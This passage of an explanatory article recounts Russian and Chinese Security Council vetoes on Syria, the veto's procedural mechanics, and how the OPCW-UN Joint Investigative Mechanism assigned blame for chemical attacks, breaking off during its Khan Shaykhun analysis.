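# Russian and Chinese vetoes of Syria resolutions and the end of the chemical-weapons Joint Investigative Mechanism

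## How can one state end a United Nations investigation?

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism worked from 2015 to 2017 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The United Nations ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty against such weapons. The UN Security Council created the Mechanism unanimously, with Russia voting in favour. Its mandate would expire on 17 November 2017 unless the Council extended it. When the Council first voted on an extension that October, eleven of its fifteen members were in favour, but Russia vetoed the draft, as UN News reported in *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. Further attempts failed in November, and the Mechanism closed.

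These votes were among many between 2011 and 2023 in which Russia, often joined by China, vetoed draft resolutions on Syria, including drafts on humanitarian aid. The vetoes are relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals for controlling it would have rival powers share one body that checks whether each of them keeps to agreed limits. Those proposals raise the question of who could stop such a body from continuing.

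### The Convention, Ghouta and resolution 2118

The Syrian war began in 2011, after President Bashar al-Assad's government used force against protests, and lasted until Assad was overthrown in December 2024. Russia backed the government, while the United States, Britain and France sided with the opposition. By September 2013, delegates in the Security Council said more than 100,000 people had died.

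The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. Each member declares its stocks and plants to the OPCW, whose inspectors check the declaration and watch the destruction. The inspectors work for a Technical Secretariat led by a Director-General, while an Executive Council of member states takes many of the organisation's decisions. Syria did not join the Convention until 2013.

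On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, reportedly killing hundreds of people (UN News, *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria*, 2013). The United States and France blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes, while the government blamed the rebels. Russia opposed any strike and proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. On 14 September, Syria submitted its formal document for joining the Chemical Weapons Convention (United Nations, *Secretary-General Receives Syria’s Instrument of Accession To Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2013). A month later it became the Convention's 190th member (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *Syria’s accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force*, 2013).

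Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under joint pressure from Russia and the United States, and to escape air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) similarly argued that the arsenal had become a liability to Assad, and added that Russia's support for the plan had been hard to imagine a week earlier.

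Russia wrote the plan with the United States, and the text is in the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The two governments agreed that Syria should give inspectors an immediate right to enter any site and that all its chemical weapons material and equipment should be eliminated by mid-2014. They also agreed that if Syria did not comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Security Council should impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force.

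On 27 September 2013 the UN Security Council made this bargain legally binding in *Resolution 2118 (2013)*. The resolution forbade Syria to use, make or keep chemical weapons, ordered it to carry out the destruction plan that the OPCW's Executive Council had approved the same day, and required it to admit inspectors to "any and all sites". Paragraph 12 asked the OPCW's Director-General for monthly reports. In paragraph 21 the Security Council decided to impose Chapter VII measures in the event of non-compliance.

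All fifteen members voted in favour, but the deal's two sponsors immediately disagreed about what they had agreed. According to the meeting record, the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, stressed that non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII action. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, pointed out that the Council had not passed the text under Chapter VII and that it allowed no coercive measures. He added that violations would have to be "100 per cent proven". Lavrov's reading was legally stronger. In paragraph 21 the Council promised to act later, but any measures would have needed a further resolution, which Russia could veto.

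At first, the Council also had no body to supply the proof demanded. In resolution 2118 it expressed its "strong conviction" that the individuals responsible should answer for their acts, but it did not create a body to identify them until 2015, when it set up the Mechanism.

### Verification, fact-finding and attribution

Inspectors who deal with a banned weapon may have any of three jobs. In Syria the jobs had different legal bases, so one could stop while the others continued.

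Verification means checking whether a state's declarations and conduct match its obligations. In August 2026, OPCW inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs left over from Assad's time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs were empty; ThePrint describes what the inspectors examined as unfilled munitions and similar equipment. Syria was obliged to declare and destroy the bombs, but the Assad government had not declared them. The inspectors checked that the new authorities had destroyed them, not whether anyone had ever dropped such a bomb. Verification depends heavily on a state's first declaration. Syria named 26 locations when it joined the OPCW in 2013, the Associated Press (2026) reports, and inspectors were still finding munitions at undeclared locations thirteen years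 later.

Fact-finding establishes whether a prohibited act took place, without naming who did it. The Ghouta investigation is the clearest example. A UN team under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus, preparing to investigate earlier allegations, when the rockets fell. A sniper fired on the team's convoy, and during short ceasefires it spent two hours in one affected suburb and five and a half in two others. Its report (United Nations, 2013) draws on more than fifty interviews, thirty environmental samples and medical examinations of 36 survivors. Most of the environmental samples contained sarin or its by-products, and blood and urine tests confirmed exposure in almost all the assessed survivors. The team concluded that surface-to-surface rockets containing sarin had hit three places in Ghouta. It did not name the side that fired them in its conclusions, because its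 task was to "ascertain the facts" of the alleged use.

The OPCW worked under the same limit when it set up a standing Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in April 2014. The mission determines whether someone used toxic chemicals as weapons, and the OPCW states that the mission's mandate does not include identifying who used them. Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious*, part of a series on the Syrian chemical attacks, notes that UN investigations in the 1980s also had no power to assign blame.

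Attribution means identifying those who carried out, ordered or otherwise took part in an attack. When the Fact-Finding Mission investigated a March 2017 attack on the village of Ltamenah, it examined only whether chemical weapons had been used. A later OPCW team with the power to attribute responsibility found that a Su-22 from the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade had taken off from Shayrat airbase and dropped a sarin bomb at about 6 a.m. on 30 March, affecting at least sixty people. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* quotes this finding.

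Between 2015 and 2017 this was the Mechanism's job. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *OPCW UN JIM 7th Report*, which covers the months to October 2017, gives the wording of the mandate: to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the individuals, groups or governments that were perpetrators, organisers or sponsors of chemical attacks, or otherwise involved in them. It could take up only incidents on which the Fact-Finding Mission had already reached a finding. (A third body with a confusingly similar name, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, oversaw the removal and destruction of Syria's declared stockpile and closed in September 2014. It had no part in assigning blame.)

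A government's ally has more reason to stop attribution than either of the other two jobs. A government can tolerate a finding that sarin killed people on its territory, because it can still blame its enemies for releasing the gas, as Syria did after Ghouta. That is harder once an official report identifies the brigade and the airbase.

### How the Security Council votes

Five of the Security Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten serve two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter, set out in full in the United Nations' *Voting System*, gives every member one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour. All other decisions, usually called substantive, need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and this requirement is the source of the veto.

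Read literally, the UN Charter's rule on Security Council voting would require all five permanent members to vote yes. The Council soon abandoned that reading. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate, who disliked a draft on Spain but did not want to block it, abstained, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice. A permanent member that wants to block a resolution therefore has to vote against it. Sievers and Daws (2020) trace this history in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, an update to their handbook on Council procedure. In their most extreme example, a 1973 resolution passed with ten votes although four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

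Suppose a substantive draft gets fourteen votes in favour and one against. It passes if the opponent is an elected member but fails if the opponent is a permanent member, whatever the size of the majority. Now suppose nine members vote in favour, none against, and six abstain. The draft passes, even if all five permanent members abstain. With eight in favour, none against and seven abstaining, it fails even without a veto, because it needs nine votes in favour.

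A permanent member's "no" vote is not a veto if the draft would have failed anyway. In December 2014, a draft on ending the Israeli occupation received eight votes in favor, with the United States and Australia against and five members abstaining. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes*, explain that the American vote was not a veto because a veto must defeat a draft that has at least nine votes in favor. The distinction affects any tally of vetoes. It also gives a permanent member a motive to persuade others to abstain, since it avoids the embarrassment of a veto if the draft gets only eight votes.

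No member of the Security Council can veto a procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting or whom to invite. Sievers and Daws (2025) list more than thirty votes on such decisions in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*. In January 2022 Russia tried to prevent a public meeting about its troops on the Ukrainian border and lost by ten votes to two, with only China voting alongside it. Four years earlier, Russia and China had objected to a formal briefing on Syria by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. That briefing was blocked only because the proposal received eight votes, one short of the nine it needed, and the High Commissioner briefed members informally straight afterwards. Nine members can therefore make the Council discuss a subject over a permanent member's objection, but they cannot create or extend an investigation this way, because those decisions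 are substantive and can be vetoed.

The Charter's one restraint on the veto is in Article 27, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council takes decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement. Members seldom insist on this. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine in March 2014, no Council member argued at the meeting that Russia was obliged to abstain, according to Sievers and Daws's website, The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

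### Why an end date matters

A permanent member can use its veto to block a new Security Council decision but not to undo an earlier one. It can therefore close an existing body on its own only if that body needs a new decision to continue.

If an investigation's mandate has an end date, one permanent member of the Security Council can end the investigation even when the other fourteen members want it to continue. Extending the mandate requires a new resolution, which that member can veto. Under the same voting rules, a mandate with no end date would continue if the members failed to agree. The member that wanted the investigation closed would then have to propose a resolution, win eight more votes, and avoid a veto by any of the other four permanent members.

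In Syria, some mandates needed renewal by the Council and others did not. The monthly reports that the Council requested in paragraph 12 of resolution 2118 have no end date, and the OPCW (2026) was still submitting them in May 2026. Russia voted for the resolution in 2013 and has had no renewal of the reports to veto since. The Fact-Finding Mission was even less exposed to a veto, because the OPCW Director-General had set it up under the general authority of that office, with Syria's acceptance, and it did not depend on a Council vote.

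The Mechanism had neither protection. Russia had voted to create it, but that vote did not oblige Russia to keep it going. After November 2017 the Fact-Finding Mission continued to report whether chemical attacks had taken place, but neither the Council nor the OPCW had a body assigned to name the attackers until the OPCW's member states took up the matter in June 2018.

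## Which Syria resolutions did Russia and China veto, and why?

Russia vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023. China joined ten of those vetoes, abstained on the other eight drafts, and never vetoed a Syria draft alone. The dates and vetoing members below agree with the United Nations' *Security Council – Veto List*, and the votes come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), which Sievers and Daws keep on their website. Counting from the UN list alone requires some care because it puts a draft on Yemen that Russia vetoed in February 2018 under "Middle East", the same heading as the Syria drafts of those years.

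| Date | Subject | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Oct 2011 | Condemnation and transition | Condemn the crackdown; consider sanctions after 30 days | 9–2–4 | Russia, China |
| 4 Feb 2012 | Condemnation and transition | Back the Arab League's peace plan | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 19 July 2012 | Condemnation and transition | Threaten sanctions; extend the UN observer mission | 11–2–2 | Russia, China |
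| 22 May 2014 | International Criminal Court | Refer Syria to the Court | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 8 Oct 2016 | Ceasefires | Stop the bombing of Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 5 Dec 2016 | Ceasefires | Halt all attacks in Aleppo for seven days | 11–3–1 | Russia, China |
| 28 Feb 2017 | Chemical weapons | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks | 9–3–3 | Russia, China |
| 12 Apr 2017 | Chemical weapons | Condemn the Khan Shaykhun attack; call on Syria to cooperate with investigators | 10–2–3 | Russia |
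| 24 Oct 2017 | Chemical weapons | Extend the Mechanism for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 16 Nov 2017 | Chemical weapons | Extend the Mechanism for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 17 Nov 2017 | Chemical weapons | Extend the Mechanism for a month | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 Apr 2018 | Chemical weapons | Start a new investigation to identify attackers | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 19 Sept 2019 | Ceasefires | Stop the fighting in Idlib province | 12–2–1 | Russia, China |
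| 20 Dec 2019 | Humanitarian access | Renew cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 7 July 2020 | Humanitarian access | Renew cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 10 July 2020 | Humanitarian access | Renew cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 8 July 2022 | Humanitarian access | Renew cross-border aid | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| 11 July 2023 | Humanitarian access | Renew cross-border aid | 13–1–1 | Russia |

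All eighteen drafts received the nine votes needed for adoption, so only the vetoes blocked them. The drafts of October 2011 and February 2017 received exactly nine. The only elected members to vote against any of the drafts were Venezuela, on both drafts in 2016, and Bolivia, on six drafts in 2017 and 2018.

### From condemnation to renewal

The first three drafts concerned the government's use of force and the country's political future. In October 2011 the Council's European members wanted it to condemn "grave and systematic human rights violations" and review the situation after thirty days. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011), the Council could then have considered measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and other steps short of armed force. In February 2012 Morocco presented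 a draft supporting an Arab League plan, under which Syria would withdraw its forces from the towns, free people it had detained arbitrarily and allow peaceful protest. A tougher draft in July 2012 gave the government ten days to pull its heavy weapons out of populated areas or face sanctions, and extended the UN Supervision Mission in Syria by 45 days. The Council had sent that mission, of up to 300 unarmed observers, in April to monitor a ceasefire, but fighting had forced it to suspend its work in June.

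In May 2014 France and more than sixty other states proposed referring Syria to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Syria had not joined the Court, so only the Security Council could give the Court jurisdiction over the whole conflict.

The next two vetoes concerned the battle for Aleppo, Syria's largest city before the war. France and Spain sponsored the October 2016 text, and Russia proposed a rival text the same day. The rival received only four votes in favour, so no veto was needed, as Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes UN demand for end to bombing* pointed out. In December, Egypt, New Zealand and Spain proposed a more modest seven-day halt to all attacks in the city. A third ceasefire draft, on Idlib province, failed in 2019.

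Six of the vetoes, from February 2017 to April 2018, concerned chemical weapons. The five vetoes after the Idlib vote all concerned aid deliveries across Syria's borders.

Nine of the eighteen drafts would have extended an existing body or authorisation. The first, in 2012, would have extended the observer mission. The other eight were among the last ten drafts, which began in October 2017. Three of them concerned the Mechanism and five concerned cross-border aid. Russia's early vetoes mostly kept the Council from starting something new against the Syrian government, but from late 2017 most of its vetoes stopped, or threatened to stop, work that Russia had once agreed to.

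### Libya, regime change and "unbalanced" texts

Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said after the first veto that the dispute was over political approaches and that rewording the draft would not have settled it. He objected to the draft's accusatory tone towards Damascus and its threat of sanctions, and complained that the sponsors had ignored Russia's proposals for ruling out military intervention. His main example was Libya, where the Council had authorised force to protect civilians in March 2011, with Russia and China abstaining, and NATO's air campaign had then helped rebels overthrow the government. Churkin argued that a demand for a ceasefire there had turned into a civil war and an arms embargo into a naval blockade, and that the Council should not repeat the model.

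The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called this "a ruse" by states that would rather sell arms to the Syrian government than stand with its people. Her British colleague, Mark Lyall Grant, said the text had remained unacceptable to Russia and China even though its sponsors had removed sanctions, called on all sides to reject violence, and cited Article 41 to show that any later measures would be non-military.

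Countries other than Assad's arms suppliers also worried about Libya. South Africa, which abstained, complained in the same meeting that states had gone far beyond earlier Council mandates and that the sponsors had refused to include language against military intervention. India and Brazil abstained too. India's ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, wanted an even-handed condemnation of violence and no threat of sanctions.

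The February 2012 draft met some of these concerns. It contained no sanctions, arms embargo or authorisation of force, and India and South Africa now voted in favour, but Russia still vetoed it. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), Churkin calls the text "unbalanced", says that its sponsors had proposed nothing to end attacks by armed groups, and accuses influential states of working for regime change. The charge of imbalance was weak, since the draft condemned all violence and demanded that armed opposition groups stop as well. The charge of regime change was stronger. Portugal's ambassador denied it, but Germany's ambassador described the text as supporting a transition to a democratic and pluralistic system, and Assad could hardly have expected to remain in power under one.

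By July the dispute was again about intervention. Churkin said that Russia could not accept a text under Chapter VII because it would open the way to military action. Guatemala's ambassador replied that Article 41 excludes armed force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria That Would Have Threatened Sanctions* (2012). The sponsors were right about the law, because force would have required a further decision, which Russia could also have vetoed. But Russia could reasonably fear that Western governments would treat the resolution as political cover for acting without such a decision.

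Russia had a better case on the observer mission. Both Russia and China wanted a technical rollover, a short extension with no changes. Pakistan, which abstained, also said that the sponsors should not have tied the mission's survival to other issues. Lyall Grant answered that a bare extension ignored the mission's inability to operate. Even so, within hours of the veto, Britain had a new draft ready to extend the mission, which was due to expire the next day (Security Council Report, *Possible Extension of UNSMIS*, 2012).

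Libya came up again when the Council debated referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. Churkin said that the Council's 2011 referral of Libya had fuelled the conflict there, and that the Court had left civilian deaths from NATO's bombing outside its scope. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014), he also called the sources of the evidence on Syria unverifiable. That evidence included some 55,000 images of starved and tortured bodies, supplied by a former military police photographer known by the alias Caesar. France's ambassador, Gérard Araud, replied that independent experts from several countries had examined the photographs and ruled out technical alteration. He answered the claim that a referral would wreck peace talks by saying that no talks were taking place.

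Churkin's criticism of the exemption that the United States had obtained for its citizens had some merit. The draft would have shielded nationals of states outside the Court, except Syrians, and the UN would not have paid any of the costs. John Quigley, an international lawyer at Ohio State University, thought problems with the referral gave Russia and China some arguments, according to Common Dreams' *UN Reaches Dead End in Resolving Syrian Crisis* (2014). Argentina and Chad also criticized the exemption at the meeting, but they had voted for the draft.

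Russia and China also complained about how the sponsors brought drafts to a vote. Churkin asked why France had insisted on a vote in 2014 when it knew the result in advance. Samantha Power, by then the American ambassador, answered that the sponsors had held back from proposing a referral because they feared a veto, but now wanted history to record how each member voted. The number of vetoes therefore depends partly on the sponsors' tactics, because in some periods they forced votes they were sure to lose and in others they dropped proposals, which are not included in veto counts.

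Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013) distinguishes between vetoes that defend a national interest and those that uphold a tenet of foreign policy, such as sovereignty. For Russia the two are hard to separate here, because nearly every draft placed demands on a government that was also its ally. Rice said in February 2012 that at least one of the two vetoing states was still delivering weapons to Assad. From September 2015 Russian aircraft were fighting on his side, so a halt to the bombing of Aleppo would have bound Russia's own forces too. Russia said it opposed the October 2016 draft because a ban on flights over the city would protect jihadist fighters. According to the United Nations, the representative of New Zealand, which had co-sponsored the truce draft, concluded after the December vote that Russia was set on military victory.

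### The chemical-weapons vetoes of February and April 2017

The draft of 28 February 2017 would have imposed the Chapter VII measures that the Council had promised in resolution 2118. By then the Mechanism had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and Britain, France and the United States wanted sanctions on those it had linked to the attacks. The New Arab counted 21 individuals, organisations and companies among the targets. They would have faced asset freezes and travel bans. All states would also have had to stop supplying the government with helicopters, because investigators had found that it used them in chemical attacks. A committee and a panel of experts would have overseen the sanctions, according to press accounts cited in UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons* (2017).

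Russia justified its veto by pointing to a new round of peace talks under way in Geneva. China Daily's *Security Council fails to adopt resolution on Syria sanctions over chemical weapons* (2017) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador, Vladimir Safronkov, said the Western states had forced a vote despite the talks. President Vladimir Putin had already called sanctions "completely inappropriate" while negotiations continued, according to Dawn, which also noted that the talks showed no sign of progress. The United States replied that Russia simply did not want to criticise Assad's government for using chemical weapons (Euronews, 2017). Russia's argument would be more convincing if it had used it only during talks, but Churkin opposed the criminal referral on similar grounds in May 2014, when the UN mediator had just resigned and no round was in progress.

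Five weeks later, on 4 April, a suspected chemical attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun in Idlib province. The same three Western states proposed a much milder draft resolution, which would have condemned the reported attack and called on the Syrian government to cooperate with an investigation. UN News' *Russia blocks Security Council action on reported use of chemical weapons* (2017) records that ten members voted in favour and that China, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

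Safronkov's main objection this time was that the sponsors had named the guilty party before any independent investigation. This fits poorly with the draft resolution, which described a "reported" attack and an inquiry still to come, although the sponsors did single out the government as the party that had to cooperate. The objection applied better to the United States, which had bombed a Syrian airbase within days of the attack and so had clearly decided who was responsible.

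Each objection is arguable on its own, but the two are harder to defend together. In February, Russia blocked the consequences after an investigation had already assigned responsibility. In April, it blocked a demand for cooperation on the ground that nobody had yet investigated. In October, two days before the Mechanism was due to report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia cast the first of its three vetoes against extending the Mechanism, saying that the Council should read the report first.

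### China's ten vetoes and eight abstentions

China cast ten vetoes on Syria. SCProcedure's table shows only six by the People's Republic in the forty years between 1971, when it took over the Chinese seat, and the first Syria vote. Two of those six, on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, also blocked drafts about a government's conduct at home. China's concern for sovereignty therefore predated the war in Libya, and it depended less than Russia's on any alliance with Assad.

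China's ambassador, Li Baodong, based the first veto on that principle. He said that the Council should respect Syria's territorial integrity and stay out of its internal affairs, and that sanctions might make matters worse. In 2014 China's deputy ambassador, Wang Min, objected to referring Syria to the International Criminal Court on grounds of judicial sovereignty. China had not joined the Court and held that it should act only where national courts could not or would not. Wang also said that a referral would damage the chances of new talks, and that the sponsors should have kept consulting while members were divided. The sovereignty objection had not led China to veto earlier referrals. As Araud pointed out at the same meeting, nobody had voted against referring Darfur in 2005 or Libya in 2011.

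Through 2014, China joined every Russian veto of a Syria draft. In October 2016 it abstained on the French and Spanish text on Aleppo, then joined Russia's vetoes in December 2016 and February 2017. It abstained on all five drafts that Russia vetoed from April 2017 to April 2018. It vetoed four more drafts between September 2019 and July 2020, and abstained again in 2022 and 2023.

China's five consecutive abstentions include all three votes on extending the Mechanism. At the first vote, in October 2017, its representative, Wu Haitao, said that China supported the Mechanism as an impartial investigator. He added that some members had wanted more consultations on improving its work, and that the others should have allowed time for them for the sake of Council unity. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017) gives this as the reason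 for China's abstention. At the second vote, he asked for solid evidence and for conclusions able to "stand the test of time and reality", according to China Daily's *Security Council fails to adopt US-drafted resolution on chemical attacks probe*. At the third, on Japan's proposal for a one-month extension, only China abstained, as the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017) shows.

A wish for Council unity explains why China would not vote in favour over Russia's objections, but not why it abstained on some drafts and vetoed others, because China had also cited unity when voting no. In February 2012 Li said that it was wrong to push a text through while members were "seriously divided", and in 2014 Wang warned against undermining the Council's unity.

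The content of the drafts explains more, at least on chemical weapons. China vetoed only one of the six chemical-weapons drafts, the one with sanctions. It did not veto any draft that was only about investigating or condemning attacks. Its votes on other subjects were less consistent. China abstained on one Aleppo ceasefire draft and vetoed the next one two months later, and it changed its vote on cross-border aid between 2020 and 2022. Convenience may have played a part. Once Russia had decided to vote no, a Chinese abstention did Russia no harm and spared China the criticism that a veto brings.

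## How did the Joint Investigative Mechanism assign blame, and did the objections hold?

The Security Council created the Mechanism through resolution 2235 on 7 August 2015, with a one-year mandate that the Council could extend. Russia had a say in the details as well as the decision to create it, because the Secretary-General had to submit terms of reference to the Council, which authorised them that September, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016). Two years later, at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017), Safronkov, the Russian deputy ambassador, accused the Mechanism and the Fact-Finding Mission of "gross errors".

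### Structure, method and standards of evidence

A three-member panel led the Mechanism, with one member in overall charge, one responsible for investigations and one for political matters. Virginia Gamba of Argentina headed the first panel, and Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan who had held senior UN posts, headed the panel that investigated Khan Shaykhun. The investigators worked in The Hague, where the OPCW is based, while the political and support staff worked in New York. At full strength the Mechanism had only 22 professional staff, from 16 countries, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016).

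The panel could take up a case if the Fact-Finding Mission had found even probable use of chemical weapons. *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that the panel could not take up the Ghouta attack because a separate UN team had investigated it.

In the first of two phases, from November 2015 to February 2016, the investigators sorted through the Fact-Finding Mission's material. Its reports mentioned 116 alleged incidents, of which the OPCW had investigated 29 and reached the necessary finding on 23. The investigators scored those 23 on four equally weighted criteria: how severe the attack was, what was known about the munition and its delivery, how much data existed, and how much of it forensic tests had verified. The panel eventually took up nine cases. Because the scoring favoured well-documented attacks, the results cannot show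 what share of all chemical attacks each side carried out.

In the second phase the investigators built a file on each case, covering the time, weather, impact site, munition, means of delivery, damage and medical effects. They looked for circular reporting, in which several apparently separate accounts come from one source. They also hired outside forensic and defence institutes to check photographs, videos and munition remains. But according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016), they accepted the Fact-Finding Mission's material "as is", without re-examining its sources or methods. Any fault in how the mission collected its samples could therefore carry over into the Mechanism's work.

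Resolution 2235 required Syria and all other parties in the country to cooperate fully, but the Mechanism could not compel anyone to hand over documents or answer questions. It also could not protect witnesses afterwards.

In its first report the panel set three standards of evidence:

- "Overwhelming" evidence was highly convincing.
- "Substantial" evidence was very solid.
- "Sufficient" evidence was credible and reliable enough for the Mechanism to find that a party was involved.

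The panel needed only "sufficient" evidence to name a party, and used that word for all its findings of responsibility. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the panel stressed that it had no authority to decide anyone's criminal liability. Britain's representative, Jonathan Allen, later told the Security Council that members who doubted the findings had approved the methodology themselves. He was only partly right, because the Council had approved the terms of reference, but the panel wrote its own standards of evidence, as it had no earlier investigation of this kind to copy.

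### Eleven cases

The mechanism assigned responsibility for three of the nine cases in its third report, in August 2016, and for one more in its fourth report two months later. In October 2017, it assigned responsibility for the attacks at Umm Hawsh and Khan Shaykhun.

| Place | Date | Agent used or alleged | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zita | 11 Apr 2014 | Chlorine | Nobody |
| Kafr Zita | 18 Apr 2014 | Chlorine | Nobody |
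| Talmenes | 21 Apr 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
| Al-Tamanah | 29–30 Apr 2014 | Chlorine | Nobody |
| Al-Tamanah | 25–26 May 2014 | Chlorine | Nobody |
| Qmenas | 16 Mar 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
| Sarmin | 16 Mar 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
| Binnish | 24 Mar 2015 | Chlorine | Nobody |
| Marea | 21 Aug 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 Sept 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) |
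| Khan Shaykhun | 4 Apr 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

Every party in Syria could get chlorine, so the panel based its argument on how the chlorine was delivered. Experts judged from the remnants that the devices were improvised barrel bombs weighing 350 to 400 kilograms, which only a helicopter could drop. Opposition groups had captured fifteen helicopters at Taftanaz airbase, nine of which worked, by the government's account. But the panel found no evidence that any opposition group was flying helicopters at the times and places in question. It added that Syrian air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed an unauthorised aircraft, which left the Syrian armed forces as the only likely user.

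This reasoning depends on good evidence that a particular device fell on a known spot and released gas. The panel had such evidence for Sarmin, where the device fell down the ventilation shaft of a house and the gas killed all six people inside. The damage matched a heavy object falling from a great height, not an explosion. For Qmenas, the panel initially could not tell whether the bomb had held chlorine or explosives. It decided the question in the fourth report using accounts from two witnesses who had smelled the gas, hospital reports of matching symptoms, and photographs and satellite images showing damaged vegetation around the point of impact.

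Elsewhere the evidence was poorer. The government acknowledged air strikes on Kafr Zita on both dates, but for the second, the panel could not tell whether a bomb had carried the chemicals or a conventional weapon had hit chemicals on the ground. In some of the nine cases, people seemed to have moved munition remnants to the alleged impact site, and some videos showed different locations. In Al-Tamanah, several witnesses said that nobody had ever used chemicals there and that false alarms were common.

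The Syrian government withheld much of the information that could have settled the matter. It refused to describe the command structure of its forces, citing national security, and did not produce the commanders of the two airbases from which, according to the panel, the helicopters had flown. It also told the investigators that flight plans for such missions did not exist. In October 2016, however, it mentioned in its written comments on the third report that a Syrian committee had reviewed flight plans for the same airbases. The panel asked which units had supplied those plans but had received no answer when it finished its fourth report. It named the helicopter squadrons stationed at the two airbases but could not confirm who had commanded them. The Mechanism never publicly named an individual as responsible for any attack.

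The case against ISIL at Umm Hawsh, a village near Aleppo, was simpler. In September 2016 a mortar shell hit a house there, and the owner and a neighbour spent about four hours cleaning off an oily substance that turned out to be sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin. A second shell lodged in a pavement the next day. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) puts the range of such shells at only one to two kilometres. Only ISIL and the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led alliance that held the village, were that close. The shells had come from the east or south-east, where ISIL was, and ISIL had used mustard before. The investigators did not visit Umm Hawsh either, but Safronkov did not object to the finding against ISIL when he spoke to the Council.

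### Khan Shaykhun

Khan Shaykhun had about 16,000 inhabitants. In April 2017, an alliance led by the Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist group, was prominent there. The Fact-Finding Mission counted about 100 dead and at least 200 other casualties from medical records and witnesses, and concluded that sarin or something very like it had caused them. The Mechanism then had to establish who had released it.

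The panel began with eight scenarios, including those that governments had proposed. Most of the evidence it collected concerned three of them: an aircraft dropped a sarin bomb, someone set off a container of sarin on the ground to incriminate the government, or an air strike hit a chemical store.

The timing was strong evidence against the claim that the sarin came from a store hit by accident. The Syrian government had said publicly that its aircraft bombed the town at about midday, but witnesses, videos and early media reports put the sarin release between 6.30 and 7 a.m. The building on the eastern edge of town that some public statements called a terrorist ammunition depot appeared to be a medical post, where rescuers had treated victims hours earlier. The panel also looked at a house that an armed group had reportedly used as a store. A bomb dropped from the air had apparently damaged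 it, but samples taken there by the Syrian government contained no trace of sarin.

Both remaining scenarios started from a crater in a road in the north of the town, where samples had tested positive for sarin. The crater was about a metre and a half across and half a metre deep. A satellite image from 3 April showed no crater, and a witness filmed and photographed it between 8.04 and 9.17 a.m. on 4 April. The pictures showed a bent piece of metal sticking out of it and a round metal filler cap.

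Three institutes and two explosives experts examined the images. A bomb filled with liquid needs only a small charge to burst it, so it makes a modest hole and leaves large pieces of casing. Making the same hole with an explosive on the surface would have taken about ten kilograms of TNT, which would have done far more damage to the surroundings. A metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant holes. The piece of metal was also too large and too deeply buried to be consistent with a device on the surface. According to information the Mechanism obtained, the filler cap matched only Syrian chemical bombs. One institute warned that somebody had apparently disturbed the site after the impact and said it could not rule out another cause.

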